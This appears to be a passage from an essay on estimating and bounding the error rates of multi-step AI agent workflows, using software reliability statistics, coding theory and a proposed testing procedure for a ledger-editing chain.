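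Butler and Finelli show that it is dangerous to estimate a redundant system's failure rate by measuring the rate for each version of the program and multiplying. This method assumes that the versions fail independently, which experiments on such a system can refute but can't confirm. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and an engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

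Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian statistics. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing. By that rule, a second MAKER run would have about a 50% chance of success. A 1,000-hour test can justify confidence in a million hours without failure only if the observer was already more or less confident of that before the test.

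Computing has become much cheaper since then, and a company can run thousands of agents in parallel, so 58 million trials would be expensive but plausible. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation allows far more testing, but add that trust in the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is right, then becomes a limit. If the oracle misses 20% of errors at random, the upper bound on the error rate rises by only a quarter. But if the oracle and the agent get the same cases wrong, some errors will never show up, however many trials the company runs.

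One reply is that engineers can use their knowledge of how a system's parts fit together in addition to its test results. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes a way to combine failure-free tests of separate components into a cautious upper limit on the whole system's probability of failure. For a plain chain, where any wrong step spoils the result, 59 failure-free tests of each step support the same limit as 59 failure-free runs of the whole chain. This helps if some steps are hard to test together, but it assumes that each step is as reliable inside the chain as it was in the test.

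A task's structure can also change how strong a bound the same test results support. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-stage task that a developer hopes an agent can't complete. Suppose the agent fails all ten of its test attempts at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results can support an upper limit of 1% on its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results can support that limit for only 10 attempts.

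The other reply is proof. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, discuss the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it free of faults. The backup was so simple that it might be. If the main system fails on a fraction *p* of occasions, and the backup has a probability *q* of containing any fault at all, both fail together with probability at most

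*p* × *q*.

This multiplication doesn't require the two systems to fail independently. The calculation already covers the worst case, in which a faulty backup fails every time the main system does. Whether the backup contains a fault is settled before the emergency begins, so it doesn't depend on which emergency occurs.

An agent chain could use the same design. Suppose an agent wrongly alters a date or payee in one step out of 1,000, and a short program compares the dates and payees and stops the chain if any have changed. If there is a 1% chance that the program has a fault, at most one step in 100,000 should let such an error through. The 1% has to be estimated from proof, inspection and judgment. The bound also covers only what the program compares, so the expense categories would remain unprotected.

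Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. Testing has limits too. For tests of a program that might be perfect, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that, under some starting beliefs, no amount of running without failure after a single failure can restore the required confidence.

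### Channels that are unknown or keep changing

Even a good measurement describes the agent only at one time and on one kind of work. Shannon's theorem assumes the designer knows the channel's error probabilities and that they stay the same. Information theorists have worked out what remains possible without that knowledge.

In a compound channel, the designer knows only a range of possible channels, but the actual channel stays the same for the whole message. Suppose each bit flips with some fixed probability between 1% and 5%. A code designed for 5% guarantees reliable decoding across the whole range, at rates up to about 0.71 message bits per bit sent. A designer who knew the probability was 1% could use a rate up to about 0.92, so the uncertainty makes the code less efficient.

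David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian introduced the arbitrarily varying channel in 1960. Its error probabilities can change from one symbol to the next in any pattern. Suppose agents fill in a column where some write 1 for "paid" and others write 1 for "unpaid", and all of them get 5% of entries wrong. If the column follows one convention throughout, a reader can tell which from a few entries whose status is already known, and the column still carries 0.71 bits per entry. If the convention can change from entry to entry without warning, the column may carry no information.

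Interference that looks like a real message is even harder to handle. If an old copy of the ledger sits in the same folder, an agent may be unable to tell which copy is current. In the theory, capacity can fall to zero in such cases unless the sender and receiver share a random key that the interference can't depend on. Software could do something similar by giving each run a random code and rejecting files that lack it.

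Agents are likely to vary in both ways. An agent that errs 1% of the time on average might err 30% of the time on unusual abbreviations, so a new client could amount to a new channel. The agent's earlier work also matters. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues start their test agents from prepared states, and their bound holds only if the measured limits apply after every possible history, not just on average. Suppose the agent and its checker both misread "OS" in the same 1% of runs and are otherwise always right. If we tested them separately, we would measure a 1% failure rate for each. Multiplying the two rates would give one undetected error in 10,000 runs, but the real figure is one in 100.

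A model update has the most drastic effect. The error-free trials were run on the old model, so the count starts again from zero, though the new model may well be better. The checker's miss rate also needs to be measured again.

### Guarantees for the average case and the worst case

A designer who doesn't trust the error probabilities can use a guarantee that doesn't depend on them. A code corrects *t* errors if any two of its codewords differ in at least 2*t* + 1 places, because after *t* changes, wherever they fall, the damaged word is still closer to the right codeword than to any other. For example, five copies of a ledger entry are enough to correct any two errors.

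Suppose a ledger has 100 entries with five copies each, and 5 of the 500 values are wrong. If the errors fall at random, the chance that three of them hit the same entry and outvote the correct copies is only about 1 in 2,000. In the worst case, three errors are enough to corrupt an entry, so the ledger is certain to survive only two.

Protecting against worst-case errors requires much more redundancy than protecting against random ones, even with the best codes. If 11% of bits flip at random, the capacity is about 0.5. If an adversary can choose which 11% to flip, the highest rate at which the receiver can always recover the message is somewhere between about 0.24 and 0.42. Some capacity remains as long as fewer than 50% of bits flip at random, but none remains if an adversary can flip more than 25% of a long message.

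Agents' errors aren't adversarial, but they do cluster. In DELEGATE-52, most of the loss came from a few large failures, each with more errors than a code designed for the average number could correct. The worst-case guarantee holds even when errors aren't independent, as long as the number of errors a step can make is limited. Such a limit is hard to establish by testing but much easier to impose, for example with software that rejects any edit affecting more than two entries.

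### How to measure one workflow

A company that wants to extend its 20-step ledger chain to 80 steps should first fix the model version, the instructions and the definition of an error, and draw its test ledgers from real work.

Next, the company should run identical steps more than once, each time from a fresh copy of the same file. Say it takes 1,000 inputs, runs each twice, and finds that 4% of the answers are wrong. If errors were independent, both answers would be wrong on 0.16% of the inputs. If both are wrong on 1%, with a confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, the runs clearly share errors, and voting and retries will achieve less than the simple formulas predict. Khanal and colleagues cite a case from another benchmark, where GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and passed all eight repeats 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed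 all eight only 2% of the time. The company should also record whether the wrong answers agree, because a vote can still produce the right answer when the wrong ones differ.

Planting known errors in files and counting how many the checker accepts gives an estimate of the miss rate. Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so it is better to plant the 80 or so wrong answers from the repeated steps. Unaltered correct files should also go through the checker, to measure the false alarm rate. Planting a few errors from time to time after the chain goes into use would show whether the miss rate has changed.

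The company then runs the whole chain at several lengths, perhaps 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, without replacing damaged files with clean ones along the way. Butler and Finelli note that if a failure rate changes over time, tests must start from states typical of each point in the run. Here that means testing step 40 on files that have already been through 39 steps.

Researchers should do the 80-step runs last, after recording what each candidate curve predicts for 80 steps based only on the shorter runs. This guards against choosing a curve after seeing the 80-step results. It can also expose a bad forecast before anyone relies on it, such as the forecast of a constant loss rate that failed on DELEGATE-52.

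Finally, the company should report an interval. If 57 of 60 runs at 80 steps are entirely correct, the estimate is 95% and the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 99%. That interval applies to 80 steps, to this version of the model and to ledgers like the ones in the test. A figure for 800 steps would be an extrapolation, even if the curve had predicted the result at 80 steps accurately.
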